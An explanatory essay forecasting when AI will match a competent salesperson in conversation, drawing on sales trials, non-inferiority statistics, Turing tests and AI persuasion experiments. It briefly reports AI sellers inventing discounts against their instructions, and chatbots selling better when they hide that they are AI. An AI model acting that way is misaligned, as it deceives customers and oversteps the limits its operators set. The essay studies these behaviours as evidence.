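# When AI will match a competent salesperson in conversation, and what missed forecasts such as self-driving cars teach about the date

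## What a salesperson does and what is being forecast

Selling means getting a potential customer to buy, and much of it is talk. Companies now use language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, for some of that talk, in chat windows on shopping sites and increasingly by phone. The forecast is the date by which such a system will sell as well as a competent salesperson in open conversation. A competent salesperson here means a working seller with typical results and at least a year or two of experience, which is a standard well below that of a top seller. In open conversation, the customer can say anything, unlike with a fixed script or a menu of buttons.

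The date matters to anyone deciding whether to hire a salesperson or train to become one. Earlier AI forecasts have often missed by years, so any confident answer deserves some suspicion.

### The steps of a sale

Sales trainers have taught roughly the same sequence of steps for more than a century. Moncrief and Marshall (2005) called the "seven steps of selling" perhaps the oldest paradigm in their discipline and noted how little it had changed since about 1900. A college textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *The Seven Steps of Selling*, illustrates some of the steps with the example of someone who sells ovens to restaurants.

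The seller first looks for prospects, perhaps in a local business directory, and asks enough questions to find out who is ready, willing and able to buy. This rules out a restaurant on the edge of bankruptcy, or an employee with no authority to spend. The seller then researches each remaining prospect and approaches them with introductions, small talk and a few easy questions. The presentation fits the product to what the seller has learned. For example, an estate agent would not show a retired couple a house with several flights of stairs. The customer usually hesitates at this point, and the seller treats the hesitation, known in the trade as an "objection", as a problem to solve. Closing means agreeing on terms and completing the transaction. In the follow-up, the seller handles contracts and delivery dates, checks that the customer is content, and hears about the next order.

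This list has no separate step for finding out what the customer needs, which starts with the qualifying questions and continues until the recommendation. Negotiation is part of the close here, though the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What Wholesale and Manufacturing Sales Representatives Do*, lists it as a separate duty, alongside contacting customers, explaining features and answering questions.

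An AI system could be good at some of these steps and useless at others, and the trials so far mostly cover the middle steps. On a shopping site the customer has already arrived, and in telephone selling the company often supplies the list of people to call. Success in such a trial is evidence that the system can recommend products, answer objections and close sales, but only weak evidence that it can find customers or keep them.

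### Three kinds of sale

A web-chat purchase is short. Someone browsing a furniture site asks whether a sofa comes in a smaller size, and the seller asks about the room, suggests a model, deals with a worry about delivery and puts the sofa in the basket. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) ran a trial on 100 websites, including independent hotels and furniture shops with average orders above $500. Twenty of the sites had human chat staff, and the median conversation with them was nine messages long. About 11% of the visitors who chatted with those staff ordered, booked or became an accepted lead, meaning a contact the company judges worth pursuing. This share is the conversion rate, and it shows that ordinary sellers fail most of the time. Buyers risk fairly little because they can often return the goods or cancel the room, and their trust is fairly easy to earn because they chose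 the shop.

A telephone sale is harder to start, because the customer may not have asked for the call and can hang up. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues, 2025) describes a call to sell an internet package. The caller gives a name and company, checks that it is a good time to talk, asks a question or two about the customer's needs, presents at least two benefits, answers objections and tries to book an installation. If the price seems high, the caller talks about long-term value or mentions a promotion. If the customer wants to think about it, the caller points out the right to cancel within a trial period. The call takes minutes, and the customer agrees to a contract based only on what the caller says. Telephone sellers also often aim for less than a purchase. In another of the paper's examples, the agent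 only tries to book a demonstration of a business phone system.

Selling to a business can take most of a year. When a supplier offers warehouse software, for example, the operations manager may like the product, but the IT department has security questions, finance wants a lower price, the lawyers rewrite the contract, and somebody insists on a trial before anyone signs. The research firm Forrester (2026) reports that a typical business purchase involves 13 people inside the buying company and nine outside it with some influence on the decision. The sums are larger, a bad choice can hurt the career of the person who championed it, and the seller has to earn the trust of people who may never join a call.

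Matching shop staff over nine messages doesn't show that an AI can handle a sale lasting months, in which it may need to remember in October what the finance director objected to in March. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Sell More, Play Less* that their SalesLLM benchmark, in which language models sell to simulated customers, does not cover deals with days or weeks between contacts. Researchers have tested AI far less on phone selling and long business sales than on text chat in general, so a forecaster has to say which kind of sale the date is for.

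### What an AI seller is made of

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems general-purpose AI because they can do a wide variety of tasks. It also reports that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, including refining a model for a specific job.

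An agent is, roughly, a language model that can act as well as reply, though definitions vary. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's description of an agent as almost like an employee or an intern, but prefers a different definition. On a shopping site the actions are simple. The chat agents in Tannenbaum's trial could search the catalog, check availability, put an item in the basket or start a booking, take down contact details and pass the visitor to a human. A filter checked any price or discount against the shop's data before the customer saw it.

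A voice agent does similar work in speech. In the older design, one program turns the customer's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third program reads the reply aloud. As Kaewtawee and colleagues explain, this chain adds delay and can lose the information in a tone of voice. Newer models take in sound and produce sound directly, and Kaewtawee and colleagues used one of these for their agent.

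A general assistant can converse fluently and use a few tools, but it still behaves more like an adviser than a salesperson, comparing options and leaving the decision to the user. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) looked at 56 conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which users were explicitly trying to buy something. The assistant's first reply contained recommending language in 24 of them and a concrete sales step, such as booking a demo, in none. The counts come from phrase matching, the models are old by now, and Tannenbaum runs a company that makes a competing sales agent, so the study is better evidence of how assistants behave by default than of how well they can sell. The default behavior is also easy to change. In a tiny pilot in the same paper, with five invented product choices, an instruction to act as a sales representative raised the number of replies proposing a next step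 from two to five, but the number with a clear and correct product choice stayed at three.

Developers who want to change more than a model's manner have two main methods. Kaewtawee and colleagues relied mostly on one of them, a long written playbook that the model receives at the start of every conversation. To write it, they sampled about 1,000 recorded calls, studied the best ones, and compiled product facts, common objections and sample exchanges.

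The other method is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of one job and so changes the model itself, not just its instructions. Javo, the agent in Tannenbaum's website trial, began as Qwen3-32B, a freely downloadable Chinese model, and its developers fine-tuned it on material from 4.6 million commercial conversations. The model first learned to produce the seller's next message from everything said so far. It then trained on pairs of seller messages from similar moments in different conversations. In each pair, one message had come before progress toward a purchase and the other before a stall or an exit, and the training favored the message that came before progress. Further examples taught the model not to invent discounts or make claims missing from the catalog, and to answer honestly when a customer asks whether it is an AI.

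The methods can be combined. In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for telephone selling and also had their system fetch guidance from a library of successful scripts at each turn of the call. They did this because general models, though fluent, tended to lose track of a long sales plan, get product facts wrong and give every customer the same generic pitch.

### Talking, selling and replacing people

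Whether AI can hold a sales conversation, whether it can sell as well as a person, and whether firms will use it in place of people are separate questions that need different evidence. People arguing about AI salespeople often treat them as one.

A salesperson has to stay coherent, relevant and accurate when the customer changes the subject, and also get the customer to act. Su and colleagues describe selling as asymmetric persuasion, in which the seller has to persuade someone who may resist. In their tests, weaker models behaved like passive question-answering bots, while stronger ones asked closing questions and pushed toward a deal. A model can therefore converse pleasantly and still sell poorly. Testing whether it sells as well as a person requires comparing what its customers do with what similar customers do when a person serves them.

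Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, found that a pre-sale chatbot raised sales by 16.3% at a large online retail platform. Customers in the comparison group had no live help before buying, so the experiment shows that the chatbot was commercially valuable but not whether it would have outsold a human clerk.

Capability is what a system can do under test, and adoption is how widely ordinary businesses use it. Whether firms replace people is a question about adoption. Adoption can run ahead of capability. Tannenbaum put the cost of a web chat at $3.40 with human staff and six cents with Javo, and at that price a shop might accept an AI that sells somewhat worse. Adoption can also lag capability for years because of law, liability, old software or customers who dislike the idea. The retailer that Fang and colleagues studied went from a handful of generative-AI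 uses in 2023 to over 60 by 2025. Use of AI also varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than half the population used it in some places, and probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Experts also seem to find it hard to separate feasibility from adoption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and included "retail salesperson" among its occupations. It told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". As a group, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116. The gap is strange, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that some people answered the occupation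 question with adoption in mind anyway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the gap to how the question was framed. Either way, a small change in wording moved the answer by about seven decades, and a loosely worded forecast about salespeople could shift by as much.

### Why self-driving cars are the usual warning

Self-driving cars are the standard example of AI arriving later than forecast. Google began its project in 2009 with about a dozen people, Dmitri Dolgov, now co-chief executive of its successor Waymo, recalled in an interview with the investment firm a16z. Andrej Karpathy, who spent five years on self-driving at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 about a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo car around 2014. He had thought the technology was very close, but it still took a long time.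 Companies named years for full self-driving, which means a car with no human ready to take over, and many of those years passed without it. Robotaxi services now sell rides in driverless cars, usually within mapped or approved areas.

Forecasts for AI salespeople could miss in the same way as those for self-driving cars, because a demonstration needs only one good conversation with a cooperative customer, while a working salesperson has to talk to whoever turns up.

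Whether the comparison is fair depends on the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to guide a forecast. For example, a family planning a new kitchen can ask how long their neighbors' kitchens took instead of trusting the builder's schedule. The same method works for forecasts if we also account for the horizon, the time between when a forecast is made and the date it names. A prediction made in December 2026 that AI will match competent phone sellers by December 2029 has a three-year horizon, so the relevant evidence is how earlier three-year predictions about similar technology turned out.

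It is hard to decide which past forecasts are similar to this one. If AI selling is like driverless cars, it makes sense to add years to any date a company announces. But forecasts can also name a date that is too late. In a 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the estimate was 2047, 13 years earlier. Adding years to the 2060 date because driverless cars were late would have moved it further from the 2023 estimate.

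The forecaster first defines the milestone precisely enough that outsiders could agree whether it has happened, then measures how close present systems come to it. The next step is to review how earlier forecasts fared, for self-driving cars and for AI generally, and why they missed. The forecaster estimates the date last, with probabilities attached, because someone who starts from a date can usually find a definition of "selling" that fits it.

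## Choosing a test of whether AI matches a competent salesperson

Whether AI already sells as well as a competent person depends heavily on whether the test requires it to disclose that it is an AI and to hold an open conversation. If the test requires neither, AI could be said to have passed by 2019. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analyzed a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. The calls were also highly structured, so they are a poor test of open conversation.

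### Choices that move the date

An AI that matches a novice may still lose to a veteran. Tannenbaum had human sellers and AI models sell to language models playing customers, and scored each seller out of 10. Human sellers with one to three years of experience averaged 6.13, the best general-purpose model 6.21, and human sellers with five or more years 6.88. On that test, the model matched a competent salesperson as this forecast defines one, but not an expert.

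The time AI needs to close such a gap varies widely between fields. The research group AI Impacts found that computers took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play in Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), but three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in classifying images (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020). More recently, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed people and models on one scale for technical and scientific benchmarks. On that scale, the best models reached the level of domain experts around May 2025, and a straight-line projection puts them at the level of top performers around October 2027. The Lab warns that an expert-level score does not mean a model can do an expert's job. Nobody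 seems to have a similar series for selling. A reasonable guess is that AI will need a few years to get from the level of a typical seller to that of an expert, but the Go result suggests it could take far longer.

The channel matters too, because a phone agent has to do everything a text agent does while also listening and replying at the right moment. Kaewtawee and colleagues asked seven experienced evaluators to score recorded sales calls without knowing which ones came from the researchers' AI. The AI was level with human agents at introductions and at explaining the product, but weaker at handling objections and pushing for the sale. A revised version closed much of the gap. Selling in person adds faces and gestures, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that a text simulation can't capture the non-verbal cues on which trust often depends. Matching salespeople on the shop floor would also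 require good robots, or customers who are happy to talk to a screen. That could add years that have nothing to do with conversation, so it makes sense to leave in-person selling out of the test.

What counts as a sale can depend on the product. On the financial advisory sites in Tannenbaum's trial, the AI explained services and booked consultations but recommended no investments. Success there shows that AI can get customers to book a meeting with an adviser, which is much easier than selling them a pension.

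Conversion is the easiest outcome to count, but a seller can raise it by giving away discounts or pushing people into purchases they later return. Su and colleagues saw models invent discounts to close a deal despite instructions to stick to the script. Measuring revenue after returns would reveal some of these problems, and a satisfaction survey would reveal some others. Repeat business is probably the best sign that a customer was well served, but it takes longer to measure than a five-month trial like Tannenbaum's allows. A milestone that requires a year of repeat purchases can't be judged until a year after the first sales.

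The 2019 experiment showed that disclosure alone can decide the result. Tannenbaum notes that California has a bot disclosure law and that the EU's transparency rules for AI have applied since August 2026, so the version many firms can use is one that discloses that it is an AI. Luo and colleagues found that customers with prior experience of AI reacted less badly to disclosure. AI could therefore match a competent salesperson sooner because customers get used to it, even if the models do not improve.

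The definition also needs a rule about human help. If the AI passes its difficult customers to a person, and those sales count as the AI's, the trial measures how well the AI and the person sell together. A shop may want to know that, but a team will reach the milestone earlier than an AI working alone.

### Judges, simulated customers and real buyers

In an imitation test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Alan Turing proposed the best-known version in 1950, and language models have passed some short text versions. But a charming chatbot could pass without ever asking the customer to buy, and a chatbot that says it is an AI would fail even if it sold more than anyone else. Blind scoring of the kind Kaewtawee and colleagues used is more informative because the evaluators rate the selling itself, though their scores are still the opinions of people who aren't buying anything.

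Simulated customers let a developer run thousands of sales conversations cheaply and repeat them whenever a new model comes out, but they are too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and retail service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators volunteered information, stayed polite and rarely complained when something went wrong. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, a widely used simulator. In a small follow-up, instructions based on these findings made some of a simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall resemblance to people.

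These were service tasks, in which the customer wants the agent to succeed. A sales prospect may want the agent to go away, so excessive cooperation probably distorts a sales test even more.

Subtracting ten points or so from every simulated score won't correct the errors, because they run in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They found that simulators made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Switching simulators moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Su and colleagues had the same problem in selling, where changing the simulated buyer changed their ranking of models.

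A randomized trial assigns real customers to an AI or a human by chance and counts what they buy. It is the only one of these tests that measures selling directly, but it is slow, it covers particular products over a few months, and newer models may be out before the results are. The results can also be biased when customers choose whether to talk. If the words "AI assistant" put off people who dislike bots, those who stay may be keener buyers, which would make the AI look better than it is. The safest analysis counts every customer assigned to each group, including those who never chat. But most website visitors never chat, so a real difference among those who do is hard to detect this way.

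Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of checks. Improvement against simulated customers is useful early evidence for a forecast, but only tests with real buyers can establish whether AI matches a competent salesperson.

### Showing that an AI is no worse

No trial can show that two sellers are exactly equal, because chance always leaves some uncertainty. Medical researchers have the same problem when a new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects than an old one and only needs to be about as effective. They use a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), applies quite well to selling.

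Suppose human sellers convert 11.2% of their conversations, the rate in Tannenbaum's website trial, and a firm would accept an AI whose rate is up to a tenth lower, a margin of 1.12 percentage points. The firm writes this margin down before the trial starts. It randomly assigns customers to the AI or a human seller, subtracts the human conversion rate from the AI's, and calculates a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The AI is non-inferior if the lower end of the interval is above −1.12 points.

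An interval from −0.6 to +0.8 passes, though the AI may be slightly worse. An interval from −1.5 to +1.5 fails even though the two rates were identical, because the trial was too small to rule out a serious shortfall. An interval from −0.9 to −0.1 passes even though the AI is reliably worse, because the difference is smaller than the margin. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes such a product as both non-inferior and inferior.

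Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because afterward anyone can pick a favorable one. Tannenbaum's plan set it at 10% because the AI costs much less, but the results section cites 7%. The result met both margins, so the discrepancy didn't change the conclusion in this case.

A tenth is fairly strict by medical standards. In *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, the median margin for trials that compared proportions was about a fifth of the control group's rate. But some customers would have bought without any seller. If that share is 9%, the human adds only 2.2 points, and an AI that loses 1.12 points has lost about half of that. For the same reason, the FDA starts from how much the old treatment achieves compared with no treatment. If the old treatment had no effect in the trial, matching it doesn't show that the new one works. A good sales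 trial therefore needs a third group of customers who get no seller, as Tannenbaum's trial had.

Sloppy work is another danger because, as Schumi and Wittes point out, it tends to hide a real shortfall in a non-inferiority trial, whereas in an ordinary trial it tends to hide a real benefit. If the two groups get mixed up, as when human staff paste in replies from a chatbot, their results look alike and the AI passes. Schumi and Wittes also insist on a "fair fight", which rules out comparing the AI with an exhausted night shift. Each new AI should be compared with people, not the previous AI, because three successive losses of a tenth would leave only 73% of the original human conversion rate.

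### How many sales a trial needs

The usual calculation, as *Superiority and non-inferiority* explains, assumes that the two sellers are equally good and works out how large a trial must be to exclude the margin. For conversion rates it is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of conversations in each arm, meaning each group of customers, p is the conversion rate and d is the margin. The term p × (1 − p) measures how much the result of a single conversation varies by chance, and the 2 is there because both groups vary. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and limits the risk of passing an AI that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives an AI that truly equals the human an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. The two numbers add up to 2.8, and 2.8² is 7.84. For web chat this gives:

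n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.112 × 0.888 / 0.0112² ≈ 12,400

That is almost 25,000 conversations in total, which is feasible for a group of busy websites. The 20 staffed sites in Tannenbaum's trial produced about 52,000 human chats in five months.

The table applies the formula to other cases. The phone and business rates are illustrative assumptions.

| Sale | Human success rate | Margin | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
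| Web chat | 11.2% | 1.12 points | 12,400 conversations |
| Web chat, wider margin | 11.2% | 2.24 points | 3,100 conversations |
| Phone | 5% | 0.5 points | 29,800 calls |
| Business deal | 20% | 2 points | 6,300 deals |
| Business deal, wider margin | 20% | 4 points | 1,600 deals |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of conversations a trial needs. That number depends just as much on the AI's true ability. In the web-chat case, the trial needs about 5,600 conversations per arm if the AI really converts 5% more customers than the human, but nearly 49,000 if it converts 5% fewer, which is still within the margin. Convincing proof of parity may therefore often come only after AI has surpassed the human salesperson.

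A precise trial is nearly impossible in business sales because there are too few deals. A software company with 20 sellers, each working on 30 serious deals a year, has 600 deals a year. It would need about 21 years to complete a trial with a 2-point margin, and the AI would be obsolete by then. If the company settled for 200 deals per arm and both the AI and the human sellers won 20%, the AI's true win rate could still plausibly be about eight points above or below the humans'. Deals that share a seller also tend to resemble each other, so the trial would need even more of them.

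Parity in long business sales will therefore be hard to prove even after it arrives. Companies will probably decide based on small trials, early signs such as accepted meetings, or cost. The lack of a convincing trial by 2030 would be only weak evidence that AI can't do the job. Accepting a wider margin and pooling deals from many companies would make parity easier to test, but forecasters should still expect proof to come some time after the capability.

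### Three milestones for the forecast

The milestones below share these conditions. Real buyers are randomly assigned to the AI or a human seller, and they can say anything. The AI discloses at the start that it is an AI. The human sellers have typical results and at least a year of experience. The researchers have no financial stake in the AI, set the margin for a match in advance and, where possible, include a group of customers who get no seller.

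1. **Web chat:** Across at least ten companies, an AI working without human help is non-inferior to human sellers in text chat, with a margin of one tenth of the human conversion rate. Sales count only if they survive 30 days of returns and cancellations, and the AI makes no unauthorized offers.

2. **Phone:** An AI meets the same standard in spoken calls that end in a purchase or a firm booking. Everyone who answers the phone counts, including those who hang up as soon as they hear that the caller is an AI.

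3. **Business sales:** In deals that typically take three months or more, an AI handles every conversation with the buyer, from the first meeting to agreed terms. Its win rate is non-inferior to that of human sellers in deals pooled from many companies, with a margin of one fifth of the human rate. A manager may approve prices and sign the contract but may not talk to the buyer.

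## Comparing AI with skilled people in conversation and persuasion

Language models can already pass as people in text chats, and in experiments published in 2026 they out-argued champion debaters and raised more money than professional fundraisers. The debaters and fundraisers had to do much of what a salesperson does in conversation, though they weren't selling a product. The models are weaker in speech but improving fast.

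### Passing as a person

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of UC San Diego ran the best-known recent Turing test, releasing their results in 2025 and publishing them in PNAS in 2026. They used Turing's original three-party design, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person. Nearly 500 people took part, and the chats lasted five minutes, the length Turing used in his 1950 forecast. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which is close to chance, the older GPT-4o 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

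The two leading models did this well only when the researchers told them what sort of person to play. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. A later test in Finland removed most of this help. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own instructions. They expected it to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Many of them took slang as a sign of a human, which made their guesses worse than chance. With only 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges being right nearly two-thirds of the time, so it is much weaker evidence than the American test.

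Passing as human is harder for AI in speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, played recorded conversations to 397 people, who had to decide whether one of the speakers was a machine. Listeners judged the nine voice systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems were close to human level at following the conversation and remembering what the other person had said, but mechanical rhythm, misplaced stress and unconvincing emotion gave them away. They would probably have done worse on a live call, because the recordings mostly lasted a minute or less and the researchers had evened out the pauses. But the researchers collected these judgments by September 2025, so the systems tested are more than a year old.

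Passing as a person and selling take different skills. Jones describes the Turing test as a game about lying, and Bergen thinks the models win it by making mistakes as a person would. Neither skill helps a customer choose a product. The results from text-based tests are still useful to a forecaster, because the judges could ask anything and were trying to catch the model out. A model that can pass under that questioning for half an hour can probably stay coherent through a web-chat sale.

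### Arguing against experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who were very good at persuasion and had strong reasons to try. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, and registered their plans before collecting data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured persuasion as the extra change in opinion compared with that group. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including versions of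 Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to rely on information.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champions. One group was 87 people from the top tenth or so of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also chose the issues they expected to argue best. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

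Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus averaging £8 to £10 per conversation, which increased with their persuasiveness relative to the AI. The table shows the other terms and the results in percentage points.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
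| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | £30 | The same research, 8 hours of coaching, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance. The AI's lead of 4.1 points after coaching comes from the second experiment alone. Its lead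 over the same debaters before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching may have closed part of the gap.

The human average does not appear to hide any individuals who were more persuasive than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects, and none was above the AI's average of 13.9 points. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9. A competent salesperson is a much lower standard than a champion debater, although selling and debating are different skills.

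### The advantage of writing more, faster

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each one. The AI wrote 294 words and replied almost instantly. To find out how much this mattered, the second experiment included an AI limited to about the debaters' message length and response time. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

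The slowed AI tied with very strong opponents, though the result is imprecise. A tenth of the coached debaters' effect is about one point, so the AI would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of one tenth of that effect but pass one with a margin of one fifth.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from delivering more material in the same number of messages, rather than from understanding people better. Participants' ratings fit this. Slowing the AI down mainly lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell about half as much. They also found the slowed AI more human-like even though it persuaded them less, which is another reason not to treat a Turing test as a test of sales ability.

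Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was persuasive because of the number of factual claims it made. The normal AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation and were still as persuasive as an AI that made 12. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

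Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell when a persuader had made things up. This is a worry for sellers, because a model that wins sales with half-true product claims may lose many of them within the 30 days that the web-chat milestone allows for returns.

The speed result also suggests that AI should match salespeople in web chat before it does by phone. In a chat window, an AI can use its full speed. On the phone, a 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say at a normal pace, and few customers would sit through it. An AI selling by phone therefore has to make the sale with roughly as many words as a person would use. The tie suggests that it can, but gives no reason to expect it to do much better than a person.

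### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment involved money, because changing an opinion in a survey costs nothing. Participants talked about Save the Children with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

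People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

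The share of people who donated was six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who donated gave 12.9p more on average. In sales terms, the first figure is closer to conversion rate and the second to order size. On this evidence, AI may have a bigger advantage over people in getting willing customers to spend more than in winning over reluctant ones.

### From persuasion to selling

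The researchers in these experiments neither told participants whether they were talking to an AI nor asked them to guess, so the results are weak evidence of how an AI would perform if it disclosed what it is. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. But disclosure made the chatbots in the 2019 sales calls much less effective, so only a test with disclosure can show how much of the AI's lead would remain.

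The participants were also unusually patient. They had signed up for the study and earned about £12 an hour, while a shopper can close the window and may not read 294 words about a product. The £1 came from the researchers, so participants weren't deciding whether to spend their own money. People who volunteer for online conversations may also be easier to persuade than people who don't.

Some of the rules made the task harder for the humans, who couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for a reply. Real chat staff can often do both. The canvassers had also presumably learned their trade in spoken conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople might do better than the people they tested.

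The conversations were also between strangers who would never speak again, and most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. People from the charity experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The fading hardly matters for a sofa once the return period is over, but it matters a great deal for a subscription the customer can cancel, or for warehouse software that a buying committee discusses for most of a year.

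There is a little evidence on repeated contact. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five questions on subjects such as physics and probability with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, participants trusted the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a record of good advice raised trust in the AI more than in the humans. But the human advisers were just other participants, and discussing quiz questions for at most 25 minutes is very different from a business relationship.

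In web chat, AI can probably match a competent seller, because its lead over experts is large enough that it could lose much of that lead when customers are impatient or know they are talking to an AI. Confirming this will take trials with real purchases. The experiments are almost no help with long business sales, because those buyers take far longer than 14 minutes to decide.

### Interviewing job applicants by phone

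The best field evidence that AI can handle a spoken conversation comes from hiring. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, and could adapt their follow-up questions to the applicant. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The AI said at the start that it was an AI, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

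Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a 12% increase. Those assigned to the AI were also 17% more likely to get a job and still be in it a month later. The extra offers are more likely to have come from the AI's thoroughness than from leniency, since it covered 6.8 topics on average, against 5.5 for the human interviewers. Recruiters gave higher scores to applicants the AI had interviewed, so leniency could explain some of the offers, but lenient hiring should have produced worse workers. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

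The firm's own recruiters had not expected this. Only 15% of those surveyed predicted that AI interviews would lead to more offers, and 61% thought the interviews would be of lower quality. People can underrate AI at their own jobs, so salespeople may also underestimate how soon AI will match them.

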